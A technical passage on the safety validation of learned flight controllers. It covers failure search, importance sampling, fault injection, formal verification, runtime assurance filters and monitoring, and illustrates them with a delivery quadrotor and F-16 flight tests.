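Most random runs are wasted on flights in which nothing goes wrong. A search instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) separates three tasks: finding any input that causes a failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

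Falsification usually needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing. For the forest quadrotor, this could be the smallest distance to any obstacle. An optimiser repeatedly changes the wind, the noise or the position of the trees, and keeps changes that reduce this distance. The search can find a crash quickly, but the crash may depend on unrealistic conditions, such as a hurricane-force gust that reverses direction every tenth of a second.

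Adaptive stress testing avoids this by looking for the most likely failure. A second learned policy controls the disturbances and receives a reward for causing a failure with disturbances that are common in normal operation. In effect, it tries to solve

$$\max_{x_1,\ldots,x_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the flight ending in failure}$$

where *x*_t is the disturbance at step *t*, *s*_t is the state of the simulation, and *p* describes how likely each disturbance is in that state. Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m/s and are independent from step to step. If either one gust of 10 m/s or five successive gusts of 4 m/s would push the quadrotor into a tree, the search should prefer the five smaller gusts, because that sequence is about 12 times as likely. It is also the more useful discovery, since a team might dismiss the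 10 m/s gust as bad luck.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an early use of the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, to search for the most likely paths to a mid-air collision. The method needs only a simulator that accepts disturbances and reports the outcome, so testers can apply it to a learned policy without examining the network. Like other falsification methods, however, it tends to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored, according to Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*.

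#### A recent search on a drone autopilot

Each simulated flight can take minutes, so some search methods train a surrogate, a fast approximation of the simulator, to pick out promising tests. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) applied this approach to PX4-Avoidance, a camera-based obstacle avoidance system for the PX4 autopilot. PX4-Avoidance is a conventional planner rather than a learned policy, but the search treats it as a black box and would work the same way on a learned policy.

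Each test places two box-shaped obstacles near the flight path. Ten numbers describe their sizes, positions and angles. A test is critical if the aircraft comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle. The researchers simulated 2,716 random arrangements around a single straight path and trained a small neural network to predict the aircraft's closest distance to an obstacle. For other missions, they rotated and shifted one leg of the route to match the straight path, so that the same network could rank new arrangements. They then simulated only arrangements that the network predicted would be critical and different from one another.

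Of 900 simulations chosen this way, 375 were critical (42%), compared with 265 of the 2,716 random ones (about 10%). The gain is smaller when the simulations used to train the surrogate are included, since all 3,616 together produced 640 critical tests, or 18%. The search is worthwhile if testers reuse the surrogate on many missions, as it was designed for.

Reusing the surrogate on other missions worked only partly. Its typical error was 0.50 m on random tests around the original path, 0.71 m on a mission that crossed the obstacle area once, and 1.35 m and 1.46 m on missions that crossed it two and three times. The last two errors are nearly as large as the 1.5 m threshold. Shrinah and colleagues attribute them to the extra legs, on which the aircraft can meet the same obstacles again. The surrogate's training data included no such repeat encounters.

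In a comparison based on the rules of a 2026 testing competition, their method produced the most varied obstacles on all three missions but ranked only third or fourth for the variety of flight paths. Because ten different-looking obstacle arrangements may all cause the same late turn, a team should count kinds of failure as well as failed runs.

Another 73 of the 900 simulations ended because the aircraft had not finished within 500 seconds. The competition's rules don't count these timeouts as critical, but for a delivery quadrotor, hovering in front of a tree until the battery runs low is a failure, so the search needs a separate score for it.

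Searches can also cover conditions that are harder to express as distances. *AutoODD* (2025) applies such a search to a learned system that detects other aircraft and may fail only under particular combinations of weather, season, cloud and background.

### Why the failures found are not a rate

Shrinah and colleagues selected tests they expected to be critical, so the 42% they found isn't the chance that a drone will come close to an obstacle in service. A better search would raise the percentage without making the aircraft any less safe.

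The failure rate in a search for failures can be much higher than the rate expected in operation. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. Their search found 571 failures in 999 tests, or 57%. After weighting the conditions by how often they expected them in operation, they estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, about a hundred times lower. At that rate, 999 random tests from the same operating conditions would have produced about six failures.

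The 0.58% depends on those weights. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles average 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°, but suggest learning the distribution from flight records instead. Developers of airborne collision avoidance systems have used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States to build statistical models of how aircraft encounter each other (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Nobody has an equivalent record of delivery drones' encounters with branches, so a failure rate for the forest quadrotor would depend partly on guesses about trees and wind.

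#### Correcting for the choice of tests

Importance sampling makes it possible to concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate a rate. Testers draw runs from a distribution *q* that favours failures, instead of the operating distribution *p*, and correct each failure by the ratio of the two:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]$$

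Suppose strong gusts accompany 1% of the quadrotor's encounters with trees in service, and a team includes them in half of its 1,000 tests (these numbers are invented). Each failure in a strong gust then counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If 100 of the 500 gusty tests fail and none of the calm ones do, the raw failure rate is 10%, but the estimated rate in service is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%.

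The calm runs still matter because the aircraft meets 99% of its trees in calm air. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in those conditions. The true overall rate could therefore be several times the estimate, and a team that tested only in strong gusts would not know this.

Choosing *q* by hand is very hard when each run contains hundreds of random disturbances. Delecki and colleagues trained a network to choose disturbances based on the simulation's current state. They tested it on an aircraft collision avoidance system with perfect information about the other aircraft, and on an F-16 system that prevents crashes into the ground. The two systems fail about 2 and 7 times in 100,000 runs respectively, according to reference estimates from 10 million random runs. With 50,000 runs per estimate, their method was off by an average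 of 18% for collision avoidance and 9% for the F-16. Random sampling was off by 54% and 74%, which is unsurprising because 50,000 random runs contain only one to three failures on average.

The corrected estimate can also be far too low. If *q* never produces a certain kind of failure, that kind adds nothing to the sum, and the result gives no sign that it is missing. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) tested four versions of importance sampling on a diving F-16 with drifting sensors. The aircraft failed, by hitting the ground or stalling, in about one of every 1,600 runs. Estimates from the best version were 49% too low on average, and those from the next best were 64% too low. The other two versions found stalls but no ground collisions, and they put the failure rate at roughly one in a million, more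 than 99% too low.

Those two versions averaged more than 100,000 simulations, more than the best version used. The same number of ordinary random runs would have produced about 60 failures and exposed the mistake. When a search suggests that failures are extremely rare, a random sample is a worthwhile check, even though it can't confirm the exact figure.

### Faults in the flight computer

A sound policy can also issue a bad command because of a hardware error. Radiation or an unsteady voltage can flip a single bit, changing a number without stopping the program. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and they study it by flipping bits on purpose.

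Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *MAVFI*, injected faults into simulated drone flights. Their drone used a conventional chain of programs in which perception built a map from camera data, planning chose a path, and control followed it. They flipped one bit per flight and ran 300 such flights in each of four environments, along with 100 flights without a fault.

| Environment | No fault | One flipped bit | Flipped bit, with detection and recovery |
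|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 95% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 84.7% |

The last column shows the better of two methods tested, in which a small neural network monitors how the values passed between the programs change from moment to moment. If the pattern looks abnormal, the computer recalculates the control command. This added at most 0.0062% to the computing time.

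Hsiao and colleagues found that faults in planning and control did more damage than faults in perception, except those in the perception program that checks for collisions. If a flipped bit erases one block of an obstacle from the map, the neighbouring blocks still mark the obstacle, whereas a wrong velocity goes almost directly to the motors. This ranking is plausible, but the evidence is modest because they made 100 flights for each program and the success rate fell by at most 8 percentage points.

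The effect of a flipped bit also depends on its position. Computers store such numbers as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Checking that each value is within a sensible range would catch the larger error, and the smaller one hardly affects the flight.

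A learned policy that turns observations straight into commands has no map or planned path to monitor. A flipped bit in one of its stored weights can also distort every later command until the computer reloads the network. Hsiao and colleagues did not test memory faults because they assumed error-correcting memory would repair them. A team whose flight computer lacks such memory should also inject faults into the stored network.

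Researchers injected the fault in every faulty flight, so none of the percentages in the table is a failure rate per flight hour. They do help measure how well a safeguard works. In the more recent swarm design by Giacomossi and colleagues, a monitor has to catch more than 99.91% of flight-computer failures. By the rule of three, an engineer would have to inject about 3,300 representative faults and see the monitor catch every one to support that figure.

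### Errors in the simulator

More simulated runs reduce the random error in an estimated failure rate but not the error caused by inaccuracies in the simulator, so the estimate can be precise but wrong. For example, an aircraft flying at 15 m/s travels 1.8 m in 0.12 s, the difference between the real and simulated motor response times mentioned earlier. A policy could therefore avoid 3,000 simulated trees in a row and still turn too late at the first real one.

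Engineers can look for such errors by recording a real flight, sending the same commands to the simulated aircraft and comparing the motion. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) compares the rotation rates of Crazyflie drones in this way. It then uses the simulator to train networks to hover and perform backflips, and varies the model's parameters during training to study how simulation and flight differ. A model that matches gentle flight may still be wrong in a hard turn or close to a tree trunk, where the airflow is different, so the recorded flights should include the manoeuvres that matter for safety.

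Flight tests of collision avoidance systems can find problems that remain after extensive simulation. During the development of ACAS Xa, which warns airline pilots and tells them to climb or descend, the team flew 279 scripted encounters. According to Katz and colleagues, these revealed several performance problems, and the team used the data to correct its simulation tools. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in ordinary traffic, which led to further changes to its alerts and to how it tracked other aircraft.

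The 279 encounters were useful for testing the simulator's predictions. They could not have measured a collision rate, and the team arranged them so that the aircraft always stayed safely apart. A drone team can use its few real flights in the same way, by flying in conditions close to the limits its searches found, with foam posts in place of trees. If the simulator predicts a closest distance of 0.6 m and the aircraft passes at 0.2 m, the team should correct the simulator before relying on any failure rate it produced.

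### What formal verification can prove

Tests cover a finite number of inputs. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, so for a small enough network it can prove a conditional guarantee of the kind Burton describes. Katz and colleagues give an example from collision avoidance, where researchers used a neural network to compress the large tables that determine the system's advice. A verification tool can check whether the network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are in level flight and the other aircraft is below. The tool returns either a proof or an input that breaks the rule.

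The difficulty comes from the number of cases. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive value and replace a negative one with zero. For any one combination of positive and negative units, the network reduces to linear equations. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so a verification tool can finish only by ruling out large groups of them at once. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. It puts the practical limit of exact methods at a few thousand neurons and adds that they require full access to the network's parameters, which a supplier may not provide.

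A proof about single commands also doesn't show that a whole flight is safe. The forest quadrotor's network might always brake when a trunk is near, yet brake too gently to avoid hitting it. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a drug-delivery controller, notes that tools that examine a network in isolation have this limitation. It describes an approach called VerSAILLE that overcomes the limitation by combining two proofs. Researchers have demonstrated VerSAILLE on airborne collision avoidance.

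A simplified version for the quadrotor begins with a rule for safe states. If the aircraft can always brake at 5 m/s², a state is safe when

$$d-0.25\geq\frac{v^2}{2\times5}$$

where *d* is the distance to the trunk in metres and *v* is the speed towards it in metres per second. At 15 m/s, the aircraft must be at least 22.75 m away. One proof shows that an aircraft in a safe state can stop before it breaks the margin. The other shows that, from every safe state, the network's command keeps the aircraft safe until the next command and leaves it in a safe state then. If the flight starts in a safe state, it follows step by step that the aircraft never comes within 0.25 m of the trunk, however long it flies.

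Such a proof is stronger than any number of test runs, but it applies only to the aircraft modeled in the equations. If a tailwind reduces the real braking rate to 4 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes 28.1 m instead of 22.5 m, and the aircraft hits the trunk even though the proof is valid. The proof also assumes that the distance *d* is correct. For a policy that works directly from camera images, engineers would first need a mathematical definition of which images contain a branch, and they don't have a complete one.

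## Protecting the aircraft during flight

Tests and proofs leave some failures undiscovered, so the aircraft also needs protection while it flies. Runtime assurance uses simpler, separately checked functions to monitor a learned policy and correct or replace it when its commands would lead to danger. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that these functions can be simpler because flying an aircraft to its destination is far more complex than predicting whether it will be safe over the next short period. A braking rule for the forest quadrotor needs little more than a distance and a speed, and it still applies after engineers retrain the policy.

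### From monitoring to handing back

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the event to introduce runtime assurance. The same steps would apply to the quadrotor.

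| Step | F-16 with Auto GCAS | Forest quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Predict the path of a recovery and compare it with stored terrain heights | Measure the distance to the nearest trunk and the speed towards it |
| Decide | Act when that path would enter a buffer above the ground | Act when the distance is only just enough for braking |
| Intervene | Take the controls from the pilot | Disconnect the policy from the low-level controller |
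| Recover | Roll to wings level and pull up at 5 g | Brake to a hover |
| Hand back | Release the controls once the aircraft will clear the terrain | Reconnect the policy once the lidar shows a clear route |

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system must not activate during a landing, for example, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A delivery drone needs similar exceptions, since a monitor that treated the ground as an obstacle would block every landing. But the drone can't simply turn its protection off after a sensor failure, because it has no pilot to take over.

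### Switching while recovery is still possible

An aircraft can be well clear of an obstacle and still be certain to hit it. Suppose the quadrotor is flying at 15 m/s towards a trunk 10 m away. The distance is 40 times its 0.25 m margin, but braking at 5 m/s² leaves it with a speed of

$$\sqrt{15^2-2\times5\times10}\approx11.2\text{ m/s}$$

when it reaches the trunk. To stop outside the margin, it has to start braking at least 22.75 m away. If detection and motor response together take 0.25 s, the aircraft covers another 3.75 m first, so the monitor has to act at 26.5 m.

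The backup manoeuvre determines how long the monitor can wait. Swerving 1 m sideways takes about 9.5 m of forward flight, so a backup that swerves could leave the policy in control for longer than one that brakes. However, the software would have to check that the space beside the trunk was empty. Some collision avoidance systems check several manoeuvres and use the last one available, just before it would be too late. Waiting this long interrupts the pilot or policy less often, but leaves no alternative if that manoeuvre fails.

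Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance or have the aircraft simulate its backup manoeuvre on every cycle. Calculating them in advance saves computing time in flight but becomes impractical for complicated aircraft. Simulation handles new obstacles more easily, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also describes real-time reachability, which uses the available computing time to work out where the aircraft could go. For the quadrotor, the calculation should include the weaker braking that a tailwind might cause.

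### Four ways to intervene

| Method | What it does | What it must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command limiter | Clips each command to a fixed range | A safe range for each command | Passes a harmful combination or sequence of permitted commands |
| Envelope trip | Disconnects the policy when a measurement crosses a limit | The true speed, height or other measured value, and how much room recovery needs | Acts too late, or has nothing suitable to hand over to |
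| Switch to a simpler controller | Replaces the policy while the backup can still recover | The aircraft's state, the backup's performance and a safe place to finish | Uses a wrong model, or a sensor that has misled the policy too |
| Least-change filter | Replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that meets a safety condition | How each command will change the margin from danger | Omits a hazard, or finds no command that meets every condition |

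A limiter is the simplest protection to build and check. Bowers and Thomas found that the XQ-58A's limiters could let through dangerous combinations of values, and even a single limited value can overshoot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flights in which a modified F-16's software limited the commanded load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard, the command stayed within the limits, but the measured load briefly exceeded them by a fraction of a g. The aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple lag in the model. A limiter should therefore be set somewhat inside the real limit.

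An envelope trip works well for quantities that leave plenty of room for recovery, such as height above open ground. It would be almost useless for the quadrotor's obstacle margin, because at top speed the aircraft can cross that margin between two commands.

The Simplex architecture, which switches to a simpler controller, has a precedent in airliners. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the 747's flight envelope.

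Engineers normally verify the backup before flight. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during flight can replace this verification. In such designs, software checks whether the policy's next command would still leave a safe escape route. If so, it stores that route and permits the command. If not, the aircraft follows the last route that passed the check. The backup could then be another neural network, because the aircraft uses only routes that have passed. But the check still depends on an accurate model and accurate positions.

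#### Conflicts between monitors

An aircraft usually needs several monitors, and their responses can conflict. Descending to avoid a helicopter might take the quadrotor into the trees. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first. This keeps each monitor simple, but the aircraft may cross another safety boundary as it responds. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

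Ancel et al. (2024) describe a NASA flight campaign in which onboard functions monitored the autopilot, nearby structures, the aircraft's conformance and risks such as loss of control. A separate function handled the response, so engineers can test how the aircraft chooses between responses without changing the monitors.

#### Returning control to the policy

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup remains in control permanently after a switch. They add a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it during operation. For a delivery drone, a permanent switch could turn one brief error into a failed delivery. But retraining in flight would change the policy the team tested, so it is safer to record the event and retrain later.

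Returning control to the policy immediately can cause chatter, in which control switches rapidly back and forth. Suppose the quadrotor's backup takes over when the spare stopping distance falls to zero and hands back control as soon as it is positive. The policy may then receive almost the same observation, repeat the command that caused the switch, and trigger the backup again. A better rule might require at least 3 m of spare stopping distance for one second before the policy resumes control. Auto GCAS likewise continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is no longer on a collision course.

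Testers should also start the policy from the states in which the backup leaves the aircraft. A policy trained on smooth flights may never have started from a hover in front of a tree trunk, so handing control back to it could cause a new failure.

### Control barrier functions

A switch leaves the policy's commands alone until the last safe moment and then replaces them completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a formula, *h*, that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. A filter rejects commands that would reduce *h* too fast. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks with *h*, so the aircraft can approach the edge without crossing it.

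For the quadrotor, *h* can be the distance left over after braking:

$$h=d-0.25-\frac{v^2}{2\times5}$$

where *d* is the distance to the trunk and *v* is the speed towards it. Suppose *h* may shrink by no more than its current value per second. If *a* is the acceleration towards the trunk, the filter permits only

$$a\leq5\left(\frac{h}{v}-1\right)$$

At 10 m/s, this has the following effect:

| Distance to trunk | *h* | Permitted command |
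|---|---|---|
| 30.25 m | 20 m | Acceleration of up to 5 m/s² |
| 20.25 m | 10 m | Constant speed or braking |
| 15.25 m | 5 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 10.25 m | 0 m | Braking at 5 m/s² |

If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted command. The filter protects the aircraft from the trunk but may not help it complete the mission. If the policy keeps commanding a path through the trunk, the aircraft could hover in front of it until the battery runs low, so the software also needs a time limit.

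#### Flights on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested a related method on the X-62 VISTA, the modified F-16, in September 2024. Their software continuously computes a weighted average of the pilot's command and the command for a backup turn. The backup's weight increases as the aircraft approaches the limit of the states from which the turn can still recover it.

The aircraft completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to push through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. It also stayed out of a restricted area that the pilot repeatedly turned towards. But the aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as the mixture changed, and the software began to intervene fairly far from the floor. Making the software intervene more strongly near the limit could reduce the bobbing but would leave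 the pilot with less control.

The guarantee applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. The flights show that the method can work despite these simplifications, but 14 test points are too few to establish a low failure rate. A person also gave the commands, and a learned policy might respond differently to the changing mixture. Singletary runs a company that develops such safety software, so independent replication would be valuable.

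### Filtering commands or observations

A filter can only use the positions it receives. Zongo and Wei (2026) studied this problem in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* by comparing two uses of the same worst-case estimate: restricting the policy's commands and replacing the observation the policy receives.

The simulated routes, the three speed commands and the 100 m threshold for a near mid-air collision come from the earlier study by Zongo and colleagues. A policy trained on accurate positions controls about 65 aircraft in each episode.

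The observation **o** combines the true state **s** with a false state **ξ**:

$$\mathbf{o}=(1-R)\mathbf{s}+R\boldsymbol{\xi}$$

*R* ranges from 0 for accurate GNSS to 1 for the worst degradation. At *R* = 1, the false state can differ from the true one by up to 60 m along each horizontal axis and 2 m/s in speed, while heading stays correct. At *R* = 0.25, the position can be wrong by up to 15 m along each axis. The errors make aircraft seem farther apart or closing more slowly than they are. This is a harder test than the brief, random errors in the earlier study because these errors persistently understate the danger.

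#### The barrier formula

For each pair of aircraft, the barrier function is

$$h=\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2-100^2+\alpha\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v})$$

where **r** is their relative position in metres, **v** is their relative velocity in metres per second, and α is a weight in seconds. When the aircraft are closing, **r**·**v** is negative and reduces *h*. If they are 150 m apart and closing directly at 10 m/s, **r**·**v** is −1,500. The result depends heavily on α:

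- With α = 5 s, *h* = 22,500 − 10,000 − 7,500 = 5,000.
- With α = 10 s, *h* = 22,500 − 10,000 − 15,000 = −2,500.

According to this formula, the negative value means that the aircraft are closing too fast for the remaining gap, though they may still be more than 100 m apart.

The filter lets a positive *h* fall by at most 20% in one second. At 200 m and the same closing speed, *h* is 20,000 with α = 5 s. If both aircraft keep their speeds, *h* falls to 16,600, which the filter permits because it is above the 16,000 limit. With α = 10 s, *h* would fall from 10,000 to 7,100, below the 8,000 limit, so the filter makes the aircraft slow down. A larger α therefore makes the filter act earlier.

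#### What the two filters did

Both filters assume a maximum level of GNSS degradation. They shift the positions of each pair of aircraft towards each other by the largest error possible at that level and assume the highest closing speed. At an assumed level of 0.7, each position shifts by 42 m, so two aircraft that appear 200 m apart along one axis are treated as 116 m apart.

The action filter predicts *h* for each of the three possible commands and chooses the permitted command closest to the policy's own. The observation filter instead gives the policy the worst-case positions and speeds and uses whatever command the policy returns.

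Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes for each setting. Action filtering brought no measurable improvement at any assumed level of degradation. Raising α made it less effective, and at α = 20 s it performed worse than the policy alone. Observation filtering worked much better, as these results for an assumed degradation level of 0.7 and α = 5 s show.

| Actual degradation, *R* | Near-collisions per episode, no filter | With observation filter |
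|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation also rose from 250 m to 375 m. With accurate GNSS, however, near-collisions increased from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, or from about two to eight in 100 episodes. If the events were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one of every nine comparisons. A real increase is still plausible because the filter makes the policy react to dangers that don't exist.

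Whether the filter helps a fleet depends on how often GNSS is poor. If the rates are accurate and every episode has either accurate GNSS or degradation of 0.25, the filter reduces near-collisions only when more than about 26% of episodes are degraded. A team could activate the filter only when there are signs of poor GNSS, but a convincing false GNSS signal might leave it off.

The filter's performance also depends on the maximum degradation it assumes. A maximum of 0.1 was too low for the filter to help much once actual degradation reached 0.25, while a maximum of 1 was so high that near-collisions increased when GNSS was good. Zongo and Wei suggest 0.7 to 1 for streets between tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 for suburbs.

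#### Why changing the observation worked better

Zongo and Wei attribute the result to the different time horizons of the policy and the barrier condition. During training, the policy learned to resolve encounters through a series of speed changes, while the barrier condition uses only the distance and closing rate one second ahead. Overriding a command can interrupt a series that would have resolved the encounter. Changing the observation instead lets the policy carry out the whole series based on a more conservative representation of the traffic.

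This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't show that action filters are generally ineffective. The researchers wrote the barrier formula by hand, added it after training and allowed only three commands. They note that other projects have trained the policy and the barrier together with better results.

They also point out that only action filtering offers a guarantee independent of the policy, because observation filtering relies on the policy to respond sensibly to the worst-case observation. A regulator that requires proof may therefore prefer an action filter even if it performed worse in this test.

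That guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. In the experiment, the action filter almost always found a command that met its condition, but near-collisions continued. This may be because each aircraft's prediction includes its own speed change but not its neighbours'. Both filters also assume that headings are correct, and false headings could make a head-on encounter look like a crossing one.

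### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Some monitors look for conditions in which the policy is likely to fail, even if no collision is close. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide them into three groups, using a system that detects runways as their example. For the forest quadrotor, they would ask different questions:

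- **Operating limits:** Is the wind stronger than the aircraft's approved maximum?
- **Unfamiliar data:** Does this observation differ from those in training?
- **Likely model error:** Do the network's outputs or internal values suggest a mistake, such as a trunk that vanishes between two images?

A simple check for unfamiliar data compares each input with its range in training, but it can miss unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the way inputs normally vary together:

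$$D=\sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\mathsf T}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

Here **x** is the new observation, **μ** is the training average, and **Σ** describes how much the inputs vary and how closely they are related. Suppose speed and tilt had a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are two standard deviations above average, *D* is about 2. If speed is two above and tilt is two below, *D* is about 9, even though the low tilt is as common as the high one. A strong tailwind could produce this combination by carrying a nearly level aircraft at high speed.

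Engineers can train another network to compress and reconstruct normal camera images. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar scene. Engineers can also compare the policy network's activation patterns during flight with those recorded in training.

Dario and colleagues emphasise that unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error. The policy might fly well over snow it has never seen and still hit a familiar kind of branch. The team therefore needs to test whether the monitor's warnings predict failures, as well as whether they identify unfamiliar data.

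After an alarm, the quadrotor can continue its mission but first slow down to give other safeguards more time to work. If the conditions remain unfamiliar, it can return or land.

### Estimating competence before take-off

Competence self-assessment calculates how likely an aircraft is to achieve a particular result in the expected conditions. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this method on a simulated fixed-wing drone with a 2.6 m wingspan. The drone had 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as possible.

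The drone used a neural network to predict the effects of possible commands and a planner to choose between them. The researchers trained the network on 40,000 one-minute flights with random commands. They tested the drone in 25 simulated missions in calm air and 25 in a steady 7.1 m/s wind.

The supervisor specifies a minimum result, such as visiting three targets. The software then calculates

$$\text{score}=\frac{U-L}{U+L}$$

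*U* is the sum of the probabilities of results that meet the minimum, each multiplied by one plus the amount above the minimum. *L* is the sum of the probabilities of results that fall short, each multiplied by the shortfall. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and the software converts it into a label from "very bad" to "very good".

In an invented example, a drone has a 20% chance of visiting one target, 20% of two, 50% of three and 10% of four. If it must visit at least three, *U* is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and *L* is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The score is about 0.08, which counts as "fair". The chance of success is 60%, so a supervisor should not read the score as a probability.

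| Result | Calm air | 7.1 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|
| Average battery charge left | 52% | 27% |
| Average time to first target | 17 s | 16 s |
| Average number of targets visited | 3 | 2.5 |
| Confidence in keeping at least 40% charge | Very good | Very bad |
| Confidence in reaching a target within 20 s | Very good | Very good |
| Confidence in visiting at least three targets | Very good | Fair |
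| Confidence in visiting at least four targets | Very bad | Very bad |

The assessment shows which part of the mission the wind affects. A supervisor who needs one quick visit could launch in either condition, while one who needs three might wait.

The labels can imply more certainty than the evidence supports. Even if all 25 simulations meet the minimum, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence. Conlon and colleagues also did not compare the predictions with real flights. If the simulator models the wind incorrectly, the assessment may contain the same error as the training.

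Simulating the 25 missions took 46.7 seconds on average, almost as long as the mission itself, and the software did not update the result in flight. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop to wait for a new assessment. The forest quadrotor could hover, but hovering would use some of the battery charge that the assessment was meant to predict. The team could instead prepare assessments for several wind speeds before take-off and select the nearest one during the flight.

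### False and missed alarms

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms, and the threshold in a sensor check involves the same trade-off. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) measured this trade-off for a system that detects damaged drone blades.

| Damage detected | Damage missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 46.0% |
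| 95% | 5% | 69.4% |

The paper considers the 80% setting acceptable because missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm. Whether it is acceptable depends on how common the faults are and what the aircraft does after an alarm. If the rates applied to whole flights and one flight in 1,000 had a damaged blade, the 80% setting would produce about 204 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones per 1,000 flights, so only about one alarm in 250 would be real. That many false alarms might be acceptable if each led to a maintenance check, but not if each led to an emergency landing in a garden.

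False alarms can also lead people to disable a safety system. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that pilots would probably turn it off after a single unnecessary pull-up. To help set the timing, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt it was necessary. Based on these tests, the researchers accepted automatic recoveries that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A delivery drone has no pilot on board, but an operator who sees too many false alarms may also disable the monitor or ignore it.

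*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a way to keep the rate of missed alarms below a chosen limit. Its monitor predicts the aircraft's state a short time ahead and compares it with examples of unsafe flight. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the alarm threshold so that the expected share of missed failures stays below the limit. In simulation, the measured rate also stayed below it.

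The researchers collected 50 unsafe flights. With so few examples, this kind of method can't guarantee a miss rate below about 2% unless it raises an alarm every time. The guarantee also covers only failures that resemble the examples, so the monitor could miss a new kind of failure even if its measured miss rate was low.

Teams also need to measure the harm that the response causes. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) used 10,000 pairs of simulated encounters between an MK30 drone and other aircraft, including helicopters and hot-air balloons. The encounters in each pair were identical except that the drone manoeuvred in only one. Comparing them can show both the collisions that a manoeuvre prevents and any that it causes, while a total collision count could hide the ones it causes.

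### When a supervisor has to take over

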